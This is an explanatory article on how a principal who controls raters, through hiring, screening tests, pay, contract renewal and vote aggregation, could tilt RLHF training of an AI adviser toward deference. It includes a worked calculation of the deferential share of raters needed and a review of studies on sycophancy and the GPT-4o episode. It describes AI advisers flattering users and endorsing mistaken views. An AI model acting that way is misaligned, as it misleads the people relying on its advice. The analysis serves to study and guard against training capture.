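# How the choice of raters can capture the training of AI advisers

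## What does capturing an AI adviser's training through its raters mean?

An AI adviser is an AI system meant to inform and improve the decisions of a person or body, called its principal. Developers train such systems partly on the judgments of raters (also called annotators, labelers or tutors), who compare the system's answers. Training then makes answers of the preferred sort more likely. Raters can reward candor, which means telling the principal what the evidence supports, including that the principal is wrong, or deference, which means endorsing the principal's view whatever the evidence. Capture happens when the principal gains control over the raters, and ratings that should check the principal instead reward the agreement the principal wants.

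In an invented example, a transport minister uses an AI adviser to prepare decisions on roads and railways. Every quarter, the supplier retrains the adviser on ratings from a panel of forty people, whose written purpose is to reward frank advice. The minister's own office advertises the jobs, hires the raters, renews or ends their contracts and answers their questions about hard cases. Through these roles, the office can change what the adviser tells the minister next year without modifying the adviser directly or knowing anything about machine learning.

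Some ministers already have AI advisers. In 2026 Bulgaria's minister of innovation and digital transformation, Ivan Vasilev, launched an informal advisory council made up only of AI systems, the national broadcaster BNT reported in *Minister of Innovation and Digital Transformation Establishes a Council of Robots*. The first member, a humanoid robot named Robert, accepted the invitation at a technology conference and complimented the minister's leadership. The ministry told the news site Actualno, for the article *След робота-съветник в МС*, that the council's value lies in a viewpoint that does not tire, lobby or keep silent about uncomfortable questions. BNT's report does not mention who trains the systems or who rates their answers.

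No public experiment has traced a real principal's choice of raters through to the adviser's later advice. The case for concern rests on theory, studies of labelling, leaked guidelines, and evidence from other fields where the party being judged picks the judge.

### Why the minister should not do the rating

The simplest arrangement would drop the panel and let the minister rate the advice, but good advice is often unwelcome where advice matters most. Forethought's exploratory note *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes that an adviser should be willing to disagree, and more willing when the stakes are high. An adviser that only validates what the user already thinks "is not helpful", according to the note. It also suggests that the adviser challenge a user's framing if the user would be grateful for it, either now or in hindsight. A rating that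 the minister gives on the spot can capture only immediate gratitude. A minister who is warned that a road will lose money tends to be grateful, if at all, only after the road has opened.

Experiments suggest that ordinary users also favor sycophantic AI, which tells them what they want to hear. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants held discussions with AI personas that differed in sycophancy. They gave the objective persona a mean respect rating of 3.66, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic one, and were less satisfied with it than with any of the others. The odds that a participant lost confidence were also about five times higher with the objective persona than with the baseline persona, though the estimate is imprecise (the interval runs from 1.9 to 13.6). A mistaken person may need to lose confidence, but participants did not rate the objective persona highly. AI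 advisers also do not start out neutral, since *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that AI models affirmed users' actions on average 47% more than humans did.

User approval outweighed expert judgment when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update used a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that this change and several others had together weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some expert testers had warned that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in small trials liked it. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

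The proposal is therefore to collect ratings from people with no stake in a road, who lose nothing when the adviser predicts that it will fail. There is some evidence that the choice of raters matters a good deal. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human ratings. They calculated how often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. When a user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was +23.4% among users of Chatbot Arena, an open platform where people vote on AI answers, and +3.4% among crowdworkers who rated answers for the AI company Anthropic. It was -2.3%, a slight preference for the less agreeable answer, among annotators from five countries who contributed to Community Alignment, a dataset for the study of diverse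 values.

This comparison does not cleanly test outside raters, because the collections differ in their prompts and instructions as well as their people, and none compares an advised person with an outsider. Across all claims, the preference for agreement was also weak, from +1.5% to +10.6%. Still, Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the measured preference depends partly on "who is asked". If a reformer can turn a preference for agreement into a mild dislike of it by changing the raters, a principal can just as easily restore the preference the same way.

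### From ratings to behaviour

Training from human feedback starts with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and from example answers. Someone then assembles prompts, which for the minister's adviser would be questions like the ones the minister asks. Suppose that in one prompt the minister expects a new toll road to carry 40,000 vehicles a day and asks whether the budget can rely on that figure.

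The adviser writes two answers. Answer A confirms that 40,000 is a sound basis and lays out the budget. Answer B says that the ministry's own traffic counts support about 25,000, and that tolls at that level would not cover the loan. Suppose also that B is right. The two answers then form a mixed pair, in which one agrees with the principal's mistaken view and the other corrects it. Mixed pairs give the adviser most of its information about candor, because if the minister had been right about the traffic, a candid rater and a deferential one would have chosen the same answer.

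Several raters now compare A with B, and each marks the better answer. When they disagree, someone has to combine their marks, often by majority. Coyne (2026) treats this as a separate step in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. The developer uses the combined marks to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers by predicting which ones raters prefer. It can score answers to questions that no rater has seen, so forty people influence advice on every subject the minister raises.

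In the last step, policy training, the adviser writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the adviser so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the adviser close to the model it started from (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*). How much a given share of deferential marks changes the adviser depends on a formula that turns vote shares into score differences. Some developers leave out the reward model and train directly on the pairs, but the raters' marks still steer the result.

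Each quarter, the retrained adviser writes the answers for the next round. If it has become more deferential, it will presumably write fewer answers like B, so even an honest panel would see fewer mixed pairs it could use to correct the adviser.

Ratings are only one source of deference, and perhaps not the main one in ordinary models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In Tülu 3, it raised the rate of echoing users' opinions from 84.8% to 92.0%, but lowered the rate at which the model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, from 50.9% to 45.1%.

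Those models did not learn from panels controlled by the people they advise, so Yang and colleagues were not measuring capture. But their result bears on the purpose of the minister's panel. If earlier training has already made an adviser very deferential, the panel's job is to reduce that deference, and a captured panel does harm just by leaving it in place.

### Where a principal can act

Coyne says that anyone running such a process must decide who the raters are, what instructions they get, how to check their work and how to combine their votes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add pay and feedback to the conditions that shape labels. Raters seldom control any of this. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that people with power over annotators, such as a project manager or the client who ordered the data, often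 choose which values to prioritise. In the minister's case, the same office is both the client and the principal.

| Control point | What the principal decides | A captured version in the minister's office |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Who hears about the work and who gets it | The office fills the panel from the minister's political network |
| Screening | Which test applicants must pass | A gold question (a test item with a correct rating fixed in advance) treats Answer A as correct |
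| Guidelines | What the written rules and worked examples count as a good answer | The rules tell raters to mark down answers that reopen settled policy |
| Pay | Which raters earn more, and for what | Raters earn a bonus when their marks match those of the minister's staff |
| Removal | Who loses a place on the panel | Contracts lapse for raters who often prefer answers like B |
| Combining of votes | How several marks become one | The office keeps only the majority verdict, or counts its own staff twice |

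A principal does not need to use all six. Recruitment comes before any rating, so if the office chooses raters who suit its purposes, it may not need to slant the guidelines or dismiss anyone. Votes are combined after the raters have finished. If six of ten raters prefer A and the office passes on only the majority verdict, the four candid ratings disappear from the training data, whereas if it passes on the proportion, the reward model still learns that the pair was close.

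Each of these powers also has an honest use, since somebody has to turn away careless applicants and explain the task to the rest. Whether a measure is an abuse depends on what the raters are there to do. Coyne separates three roles: extending the designers' own judgment, supplying independent evidence, and exercising authority on behalf of a wider population. A panel that exists to reward frank advice is there to supply evidence. Removing its members because they disagree with the minister would be what Coyne calls self-defeat, where parts of a process work against each other.

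### Three reasons for the same mark

Suppose that three members of the panel look at the toll-road pair and all three mark Answer A as better.

One is a loyal rater, who favours an answer because it supports the principal. This rater has worked on the minister's campaigns and regards the road as the government's flagship project. They may even find the traffic counts in Answer B convincing, but they think an adviser that talks the minister out of the road is a bad adviser. They need not feel dishonest in marking the answer down, because if the form asks only which answer is more helpful, they can take that to mean helpful to the minister's programme. Coyne points out that such instructions often leave raters unsure whose standard to apply.

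Another is a dependent rater, who reports what the principal seems to want because pay or work depends on it. This rater thinks B is right and would choose it in private. But the rater's contract runs out at the end of the quarter, the minister's office decides on renewals, and colleagues who chose answers like B did not come back. The rater can therefore be swayed by a guess about what the office likes, even though nobody has given an order.

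The last kind of rater is like-minded, reporting honestly but already sharing the principal's beliefs. For example, a retired road engineer who has watched traffic exceed one forecast after another sincerely expects 40,000 vehicles a day. This rater thinks A is the candid answer and B is the mistaken one.

The reward model receives the same mark from all three raters, without their motives, so the adviser drifts towards deference by the same amount in each case. The motives matter to anyone who wants to change the marks. A secure contract might free the dependent rater to choose B, but it would not affect the other two. An appeal to be honest would not change the engineer's mark, because the engineer is already honest. Real raters will also mix these types. A party member on a short contract may be both loyal and dependent, and may well believe in the road too.

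### Capture by design and by drift

Capture would be deliberate if the minister's chief of staff told the recruitment agency to avoid critics of the road programme. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed institutions to judge whether AI systems' statements are true. They warned of a similar risk, that some actors in politicised areas might be tempted to "appoint politically sympathetic judges (human or AI)".

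Drift can happen without any such instruction. Suppose an official renews the contracts of raters who were easy to work with, who happen to be the ones who rarely objected, and someone asks for more constructive answers in the next version of the guidelines. After two years the panel rewards deference, and everyone involved can truthfully say they never wanted that. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal was drift of this sort, since the company meant the signal to improve the model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that shared working conditions can push many raters in the same direction, and that averaging over more ratings will not remove this shared bias. This is a hypothesis, and they present no data of their own, but the statistical point holds for any shared pressure, including a shared wish to keep the job.

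Deliberate and accidental distortion can also reinforce each other. Evans and colleagues name incompetence, the gradual hardening of accepted views, politicisation and capture as sources of bad truth standards, and expect most real failures to combine them. Sympathetic judges may make the first slanted rulings, which later judges may follow simply because they are precedent. Gold questions could have the same effect on the minister's panel. If one office sets the correct ratings to suit itself and its successor reuses the test, the successor will unknowingly keep rejecting candid applicants.

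The ratings alone will rarely show which of these happened. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the datasets open to analysis typically contain prompts, answers and a label for the preferred answer, often a timestamp, and sometimes an identifier for the rater. They do not include the reason for the choice. A panel that the chief of staff packed and a panel that drifted can therefore produce the same data, with the same preference for Answer A. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to look at the contracts, the successive versions of the guidelines and the messages between the minister's office and the agency that hired the raters.

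## How many deferential raters does it take to change the adviser?

With the invented but plausible figures below, the minister's office needs only about a third of a panel of forty to be deferential before training starts to make the adviser more agreeable. Near that point, a few more or fewer deferential raters change the outcome a great deal. The calculation uses one formula to turn marks into scores and another to turn scores into behaviour. It treats loyal, dependent and like-minded raters alike.

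### From marks to scores

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. Each answer has a score, its reward, and the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If P is the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, then

reward of A − reward of B = ln(P / (1 − P))

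The right-hand side is the log-odds of the preference. An even split gives a gap of zero. If raters choose A 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is 0.41. At 90% the gap is 2.20.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines P as the probability that an annotator drawn at random from the whole pool prefers one answer to the other. The reward model fits a single set of scores to the pool's mixed preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information missing from the marks, such as the raters' motives.

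Suppose that candid raters pick the agreeing answer in 30% of mixed pairs, because they sometimes misjudge the evidence or fall for the better-written answer. This is not a harsh assumption. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, cite an estimate that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences conflict with a more reliable standard, such as expert judgment. Suppose also that deferential raters pick the agreeing answer in 90% of mixed pairs, a figure chosen only for illustration. If d is the deferential share of the pool, then

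P = 0.3 + 0.6 × d

The pooled rate passes 50% once d exceeds one third, which on the minister's panel means the fourteenth deferential rater.

The threshold depends heavily on how good the candid raters are. If they chose the agreeing answer only 10% of the time, half the panel would have to be deferential before the panel as a whole favored that answer. If they were barely better than a coin toss and chose it 45% of the time, one ninth would be enough, or five people out of forty. An office could therefore weaken its panel without recruiting many more deferential raters, by choosing candid raters who know nothing about traffic forecasts.

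### From scores to advice

Policy training balances reward against the penalty for departing from the starting adviser. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal case in which training finds the best possible balance. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training described here.) The solution is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

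where β is the weight on reward relative to the penalty. With only two kinds of answer, agreeing and correcting, this combines with the Bradley-Terry formula into one line:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (P / (1 − P))^β

If an adviser agrees with the minister's mistaken views 40% of the time before the round, its odds of agreeing are 0.667. If sixteen of the forty raters are deferential, P is 54% and the pool's odds are 1.174. With β set to 5, raising the pool's odds to the fifth power gives 2.23. The adviser's new odds are 0.667 × 2.23, or 1.49, so it now agrees about 60% of the time.

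| Deferential share | Raters out of 40 | Pool picks the agreeing answer | Reward gap | Adviser agrees after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30% | −0.85 | 1.0% |
| 20% | 8 | 42% | −0.32 | 11.7% |
| 40% | 16 | 54% | +0.16 | 59.8% |
| 50% | 20 | 60% | +0.41 | 83.5% |

Deferential raters do damage even when there are too few of them to make the adviser more deferential overall. With eight of them, the panel still brings agreement down from 40% to about 12%, but a wholly candid panel would have brought it down to 1%. Adding eight more raises agreement from 12% to 60%. Someone who checked only whether the adviser was becoming more candid would miss the harm done by the first eight.

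The direction of the change depends only on whether P is above or below 50%. The size also depends on β, and 5 is a low value. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, found that human scores were best with a penalty coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02, which corresponds to a β of 50 to 100. At β = 50, crossing the threshold from thirteen deferential raters to fourteen would raise the adviser's rate of agreement from 20% to 83%. At β = 5, the same replacement raises it only from 38% to 45%. Real training runs stop short of the ideal solution, so these figures are not forecasts, but stronger optimisation does make the exact make-up of the panel matter more.

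The result also depends on how sycophantic the adviser is at the start. Yang and colleagues found that some open models are already very sycophantic before preference training. Suppose the minister's adviser begins by agreeing 95% of the time. At β = 5, a wholly candid panel would cut that to about 22%, while a panel with eight deferential raters would cut it only to 79%. So when an adviser starts out very sycophantic, a deferential minority far below the threshold can prevent most of the correction that a candid panel would make in that round.

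Repeated training, by contrast, lets a small tilt grow. If each quarter's training starts from the previous quarter's adviser, and the penalty is also measured from that adviser, each round multiplies the odds of agreeing by the same factor. With sixteen deferential raters, agreement rises from 40% to 60% in the first quarter, then to 77%, 88% and 94% by the end of the year. With fourteen, the smallest number above the threshold, agreement takes four quarters to reach 60%. A developer who always restarted from the original model would avoid this compounding.

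### What majority voting does to the tilt

So far we have assumed that each mark enters the training data separately. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments instead keep only the majority verdict.

If three raters drawn at random judge each pair, the agreeing answer wins the vote with probability

3P² − 2P³

which is further from 50% than P was, in whichever direction P already leaned. With a fifth of the pool deferential, the agreeing answer's share falls from 42% of marks to 38% of verdicts, and the trained adviser agrees 6% of the time instead of 12%. With 40% deferential, its share rises from 54% to 56% and agreement from 60% to 69%. At half, agreement rises from 83.5% to 93%. The threshold stays at one third. Majority voting thus helps a mostly candid panel, and an honest developer has good reason to use it, but past the threshold the same rule works for the captured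 side.

Some filters that aren't called votes also increase the tilt. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human preferences, had three to five people judge each item and kept the three judgments that agreed most with one another. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier collection, used the same rule. These raters gave graded judgments, but if five people chose only A or B, the three judgments kept would always be identical and would match the majority of the five. On a panel with 40% deferential raters, that would raise the adviser's agreement to 75%.

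A reward model trained on every rater's mark may still score a close pair as if the raters had mostly agreed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar score differences for pairs with disagreement and pairs with high agreement, even when their training data included all the annotators' labels. On the minister's panel, a 54% preference for the agreeing answer could then produce a gap larger than 0.16, and the adviser would move further than the table suggests.

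The way ratings are combined does change trained models, though the one direct comparison here concerns toxicity. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained seven models on them under different rules. Raters disagreed on 85% of the items. Keeping all ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, about 53% more than the 0.158 reduction from majority vote. Part of that difference might come from quantity, since keeping everything leaves about three times as many training examples. But averaging the ratings leaves one label per item, as majority vote does, and still lowered the score by 0.229, so the rule itself evidently mattered. Majority vote weakened the useful signal here, whereas in the arithmetic above it strengthens whichever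 side is ahead, so the formula for three votes is a poor guide to tasks with graded ratings.

There is also evidence that changing the pool of raters can change the verdicts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the annotators who answered most inconsistently flipped the majority's judgment on harm for 18.6% of prompts, though they sorted annotators by consistency, not deference.

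### When answers differ in more than agreement

The two-answer example hides the fact that an adviser can agree, or disagree, in thousands of ways, some of which raters like much better than others. Shapira and colleagues cover this general case. Their first theorem gives the change that training makes in any behaviour:

change = covariance of the behaviour with e^(β × reward), divided by the average of e^(β × reward)

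Both quantities are calculated over the answers that the starting adviser would give to one prompt. The covariance is positive, and the adviser becomes more agreeable, exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger reward weights. In the toll-road example, with sixteen deferential raters and the correcting answer's reward set to zero, the covariance is 0.295 and the average is 1.49. Their ratio is 0.198, which matches the rise from 40% to 59.8%.

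Shapira and colleagues link this to the raters with a mixed-pair bias statistic. For a given prompt, it is the average log-odds that the pool prefers an agreeing answer to a correcting one, with each pair drawn at random from the answers the adviser would write. If a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the pool's preferences exactly, this average equals the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. When it is positive, weak training makes the adviser more agreeable. In the two-answer example, the statistic is the reward gap in the table, and it changes sign when a third of the raters are deferential. Shapira and colleagues suggest several reasons why raters might have such a bias, and conjecture that it is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts.

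The statistic averages log-odds, not votes, so rare but strong preferences can reverse its sign. Suppose that nine in ten of the adviser's agreeing answers are polite and competent, and the pool prefers them to a correction 60% of the time. In the remaining tenth, the adviser calls the ministry's traffic counts a forgery, and even loyal raters reject these answers 99% of the time. The pool still prefers agreeing answers in 54% of all comparisons, about the same as in the panel with sixteen deferential raters. Yet the average log-odds is −0.09, because the strong rejection of the forgery claims outweighs the mild preference for the other answers, and very weak training would make the adviser slightly less agreeable.

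This gives little protection, because in the same example the reversal disappears once β exceeds about 0.1. At β = 5 the adviser stops producing the forgery answer but keeps the polite ones, and it agrees 82% of the time. The result of strong training depends mostly on the best-scoring answers in each group, so a terrible agreeing answer does little to make the other agreeing answers less common.

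A few excellent corrections can make an adviser agree less, even when most corrections score below agreement. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which agreeing answers all have the same moderate reward, most corrections have less, and a few have far more. Suppose the agreeing answers score 1, nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 2. An adviser that starts out agreeing 40% of the time then agrees 53% of the time at β = 1 but only 4% at β = 5. The same could happen with the minister's panel if some corrections were so clear that even deferential raters accepted them. A loyal rater who marks down every correction would remove that possibility.

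A single set of Bradley-Terry scores may also not fit a panel that mixes candid and deferential raters. In that case, the sign of the statistic is a safe guide to the sign of the actual reward gap only if the statistic is large enough. For pairs no more lopsided than 90 to 10, Shapira and colleagues' bound subtracts about 0.11 from the statistic for each percentage point of average error in the fitted preferences. With sixteen deferential raters the statistic is 0.16, so if the average error were one and a half points, the bound would no longer guarantee the sign. Shapira and colleagues also construct a case with four answers in which the statistic is +0.316 but the actual reward gap is −0.066.

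*Distributional Preference Learning* and Halpern and colleagues both show that, under ideal conditions, a reward model whose scores do not fit ranks answers by Borda count, meaning the average chance that an answer beats a randomly drawn alternative. If raters see all agreeing answers as equally good, and all corrections as equally good to one another, the ranking still flips at a pooled rate of 50%, so the one-third threshold still holds.

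But Borda count favours answers that few people strongly dislike. Suppose a third reply to the toll-road question calls 40,000 vehicles achievable and mentions "some uncertainty" at the end. On an evenly split panel, candid raters might prefer it to the agreeing answer and deferential raters might prefer it to the correction, so it could beat both. Training would then steer the adviser towards vagueness, and counting plain agreement would not reveal this shift. The vague answer could harm someone deciding whether to borrow against the tolls nearly as much as the agreeing one.

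### How far a confident adviser resists

For a yes-or-no behaviour, the covariance contains the factor p × (1 − p), where p is how often the starting adviser shows the behaviour. This factor is largest when p is 50% and approaches zero as p nears 0% or 100%. Training therefore changes an adviser little if it almost always sticks to the traffic counts, whatever the minister believes. With half the panel deferential and β = 5, an adviser that starts out agreeing with the mistaken figure 1% of the time rises to about 7%, while the one that started at 40% rose to 83.5%. This protection weakens at higher β and over repeated rounds of training.

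It may also fail once the minister argues back. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from the first stage of training to release. It used multiple-choice questions and measured how firmly a model held its answer by how far that answer led the alternative. When the user's wrong suggestion came with the question, post-trained models followed it on 12% to 52% of the questions they would otherwise have got right, but on only a few percent of those where they held the right answer most firmly. When the user made the same suggestion after the model had answered, they followed it on 61% to 100%. Every post-trained version of OLMo 2 then gave up all of its firmest answers, while the released version of Qwen2.5 gave up about a quarter.

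This does not contradict Shapira and colleagues' theory, in which a prompt can include the whole conversation so far. An adviser can be sure of its answer when the minister first asks but no longer sure after one objection, which makes p × (1 − p) large again. An official would have to test an adviser under pushback to find out how exposed it is. Yao and colleagues mainly studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, over two turns and without reasoning before the answer, so current advisers may resist pushback better.

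### Tests on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues then looked for the tilt in three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. They used factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then compared the average reward of the two sets. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers meant to support the user had the higher average. The share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

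They next checked whether the tilt predicted behaviour, using best-of-N selection. In this method, a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N acts like a larger β. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the measured tilt favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. These answers came from a different model than the earlier 128, which makes the result more convincing. The split between prompts may also help explain why Yang and colleagues found only a small average rise in sycophancy after preference training, since decreases on some prompts can offset increases on others.

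The two instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or strength of sentiment. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would then seem to reward agreement. A bigger weakness, for the minister's case, is that the experiment used existing reward models and did not vary the share of deferential raters. It therefore supports the step from scores to behaviour, but the step from the panel to the scores still rests on theory.

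The nearest test of that earlier step used random errors. Gao and colleagues had simulated raters label pairs of summaries and chat replies, reversed a chosen share of the labels, trained a small model on them and measured how often its answers beat those of the starting model. While fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, ten more points of error lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The toll-road formula has a similar bend, since raising P from 30% to 40% adds 7 points of agreement and raising it from 40% to 50% adds 32. The two scales measure different things, so only the shapes of the curves are alike. Gao and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model generally failed to undo the harm. They tested error rates only up to 50%, where labels carry no information, but deferential raters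 can push P above 50% and consistently teach the adviser the wrong lesson.

The theory behind the table also assumes unlimited data, and a quarterly panel may see few mixed pairs. With sixteen deferential raters and 100 such pairs, each marked once, there is about a one-in-five chance that the correcting answers win more often than the agreeing ones. A 54% preference is two standard errors from an even split only with around 620 pairs. One quarter's results from a small panel can therefore be wrong, by chance, about whether the majority is captured or candid.

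Agreement can also rise without deferential raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy can pass from a teacher model to the model in training through neutral preference data. Filtering out up to 60,000 examples had only a weak effect on the sycophancy, though the same method reduced other unwanted behaviours. If the minister's adviser became more agreeable after a round of training, the supplier would therefore have to check both where the answers came from and who rated them.

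## When does screening raters for agreement stop being quality control?

An entrance test can fill a panel with deferential raters even if nobody sets out to recruit them. AI developers routinely compare applicants' ratings with an answer key. On most questions it hardly matters who decides the answers, but it matters a great deal when the key reflects the opinion of the person the raters are supposed to check. If the minister's office fails applicants for trusting the traffic counts over the minister's forecast, the test excludes the people the panel was meant to include.

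### How developers have chosen raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper of 2022, describes how OpenAI selected its raters. OpenAI hired about forty contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Applicants flagged sensitive text, which could be toxic, sexual or political, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers compared both sets of judgments with their own. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI applied soft cutoffs of 75% agreement and a grade of 6 for the writing, then made the final choice subjectively.

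The researchers acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and so by proxy to OpenAI's. They had also written the instructions for the labelers and answered their questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

They then tested whether the model would also please a separate group of labelers, who came from the same vendors but took no screening test and produced no training data. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened labelers did. They also agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened labelers, so the test did not obviously produce a more uniform group.

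That is good evidence that InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 in general, but this kind of check could easily miss a tilt on mixed pairs. If one comparison in twenty is a mixed pair, the 60-point difference between deferential and candid raters in the earlier example shrinks to three points when averaged over all comparisons. OpenAI's researchers said more work was needed on prompts where people disagree about the right behaviour. They also trained reward models on data from four-fifths of their labelers and tested them on the remaining fifth. The models predicted the new labelers' choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the labelers used in training, but both groups had passed the same screening.

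Screening for agreement may not have done much for quality either. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), leaving out workers with poorer agreement "did not help". Labelers agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time, which was about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. An OpenAI researcher tested against a colleague's judgments on that task might well have missed a 75% cutoff.

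Later projects were stricter. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open models, describes four tests for annotators. In one, applicants had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers, including on sensitive topics. For another, team members first answered 31 questions, and applicants passed if they agreed with the team's preferences on more than 26.

Pressure to agree can also continue after hiring. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset for training models to be harmless, employed 70 full-time crowdworkers and accepted their work only when it reached 90% agreement with the research team's standards. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Early disputes included how an assistant should handle marijuana legalisation and gun control, and the researchers blamed overly simple criteria. Agreement would rise if the criteria became clearer, but also if workers learned what the researchers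 thought about gun control, and the agreement rate can't distinguish between the two.

Two datasets from 2026 still screened raters for agreement, though both were built to test language models rather than to train an adviser. Both measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. *D2VBench*, which covers everyday value dilemmas, required annotators to reach about 0.75 against answers fixed by experts. It also asked for people with "no obvious value biases". *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, which collected judgments of sentiment in comments about Bangladesh's July Uprising, required 0.65. This entrance test excluded none of the 14 annotators, but about 2% of the later items were checks with known answers, and the project paused and retrained anyone whose agreement fell too low.

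Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic did not filter workers on agreement. The researchers invited US-based workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, identified the twenty or so who had produced about 80% of the data, and read samples of their conversations with the model. They kept those whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied, guessing that people who write well also judge well. They removed a few workers for very poor work. Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

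The researchers later found that they agreed with these workers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. Yet on a sample of about 320 comparisons, their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. Training on many people's marks had apparently averaged out some individual error without anyone removing the dissenters. The pool was still selected, since somebody at Anthropic decided which conversations were sophisticated, and a principal could abuse that kind of discretion too.

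How leading developers choose raters today is mostly unknown. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed public documentation for six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found little on how companies select and train annotators. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), developers of major models virtually stopped reporting this after 2022, though Llama 2 was an exception. The information that does emerge may come from workers. In Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, one worker said they thought the AI company xAI's training process was designed to filter out left-leaning tutors.

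### What the raters are there to do

OpenAI and Anthropic could both defend their methods, because they wanted different things from their raters. Coyne uses the two projects to illustrate two of the three roles introduced earlier. One is extension, for which InstructGPT is Coyne's main example. Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. A designer who disagrees with a rater's mark can overrule it, because the mark is a guess at what the designer would have said.

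When a rater's mark is treated as evidence, it gives the designers a reason to change their minds. The mark may bear on a fact, such as a safe dose of a drug, or on what a community believes, such as which words it finds offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 project in this category. When raters are treated as having authority, they resemble a small legislature. Their decision counts, whether or not they know more than the developer, because they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by what they decide.

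The same entrance test can therefore be sensible for one panel and ruinous for another.

| Role of the raters | Who should rate | Effect of gold questions keyed to the designers' opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | They measure what the role requires |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | They remove knowledgeable people wherever the designers are wrong |
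| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | They distort the picture that the raters should supply |
| Authority | A random or representative group | They take away the independence that gives the group its standing |

Coyne allows one important exception, which is when a designer wants only for the ratings to track the facts. Extension and evidence then no longer conflict, but the designer should choose raters for their ability to track the facts, not for thinking like the designer. For example, a minister who sincerely wants the truth about toll revenue has no use for a key that records the minister's own forecast.

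Coyne recommends the evidence role for questions of factual accuracy, unless the designers have special expertise. Extension is fine for style. The minister's office may want short memos in a formal tone, and it can reasonably reject raters who keep rewarding long, chatty ones. Coyne would give politically contested questions to a representative panel, but an elected minister could reply that voters have already settled who decides whether the country should build toll roads. That reply has some force on questions of value, but none on factual questions such as whether 25,000 or 40,000 vehicles a day will use the road.

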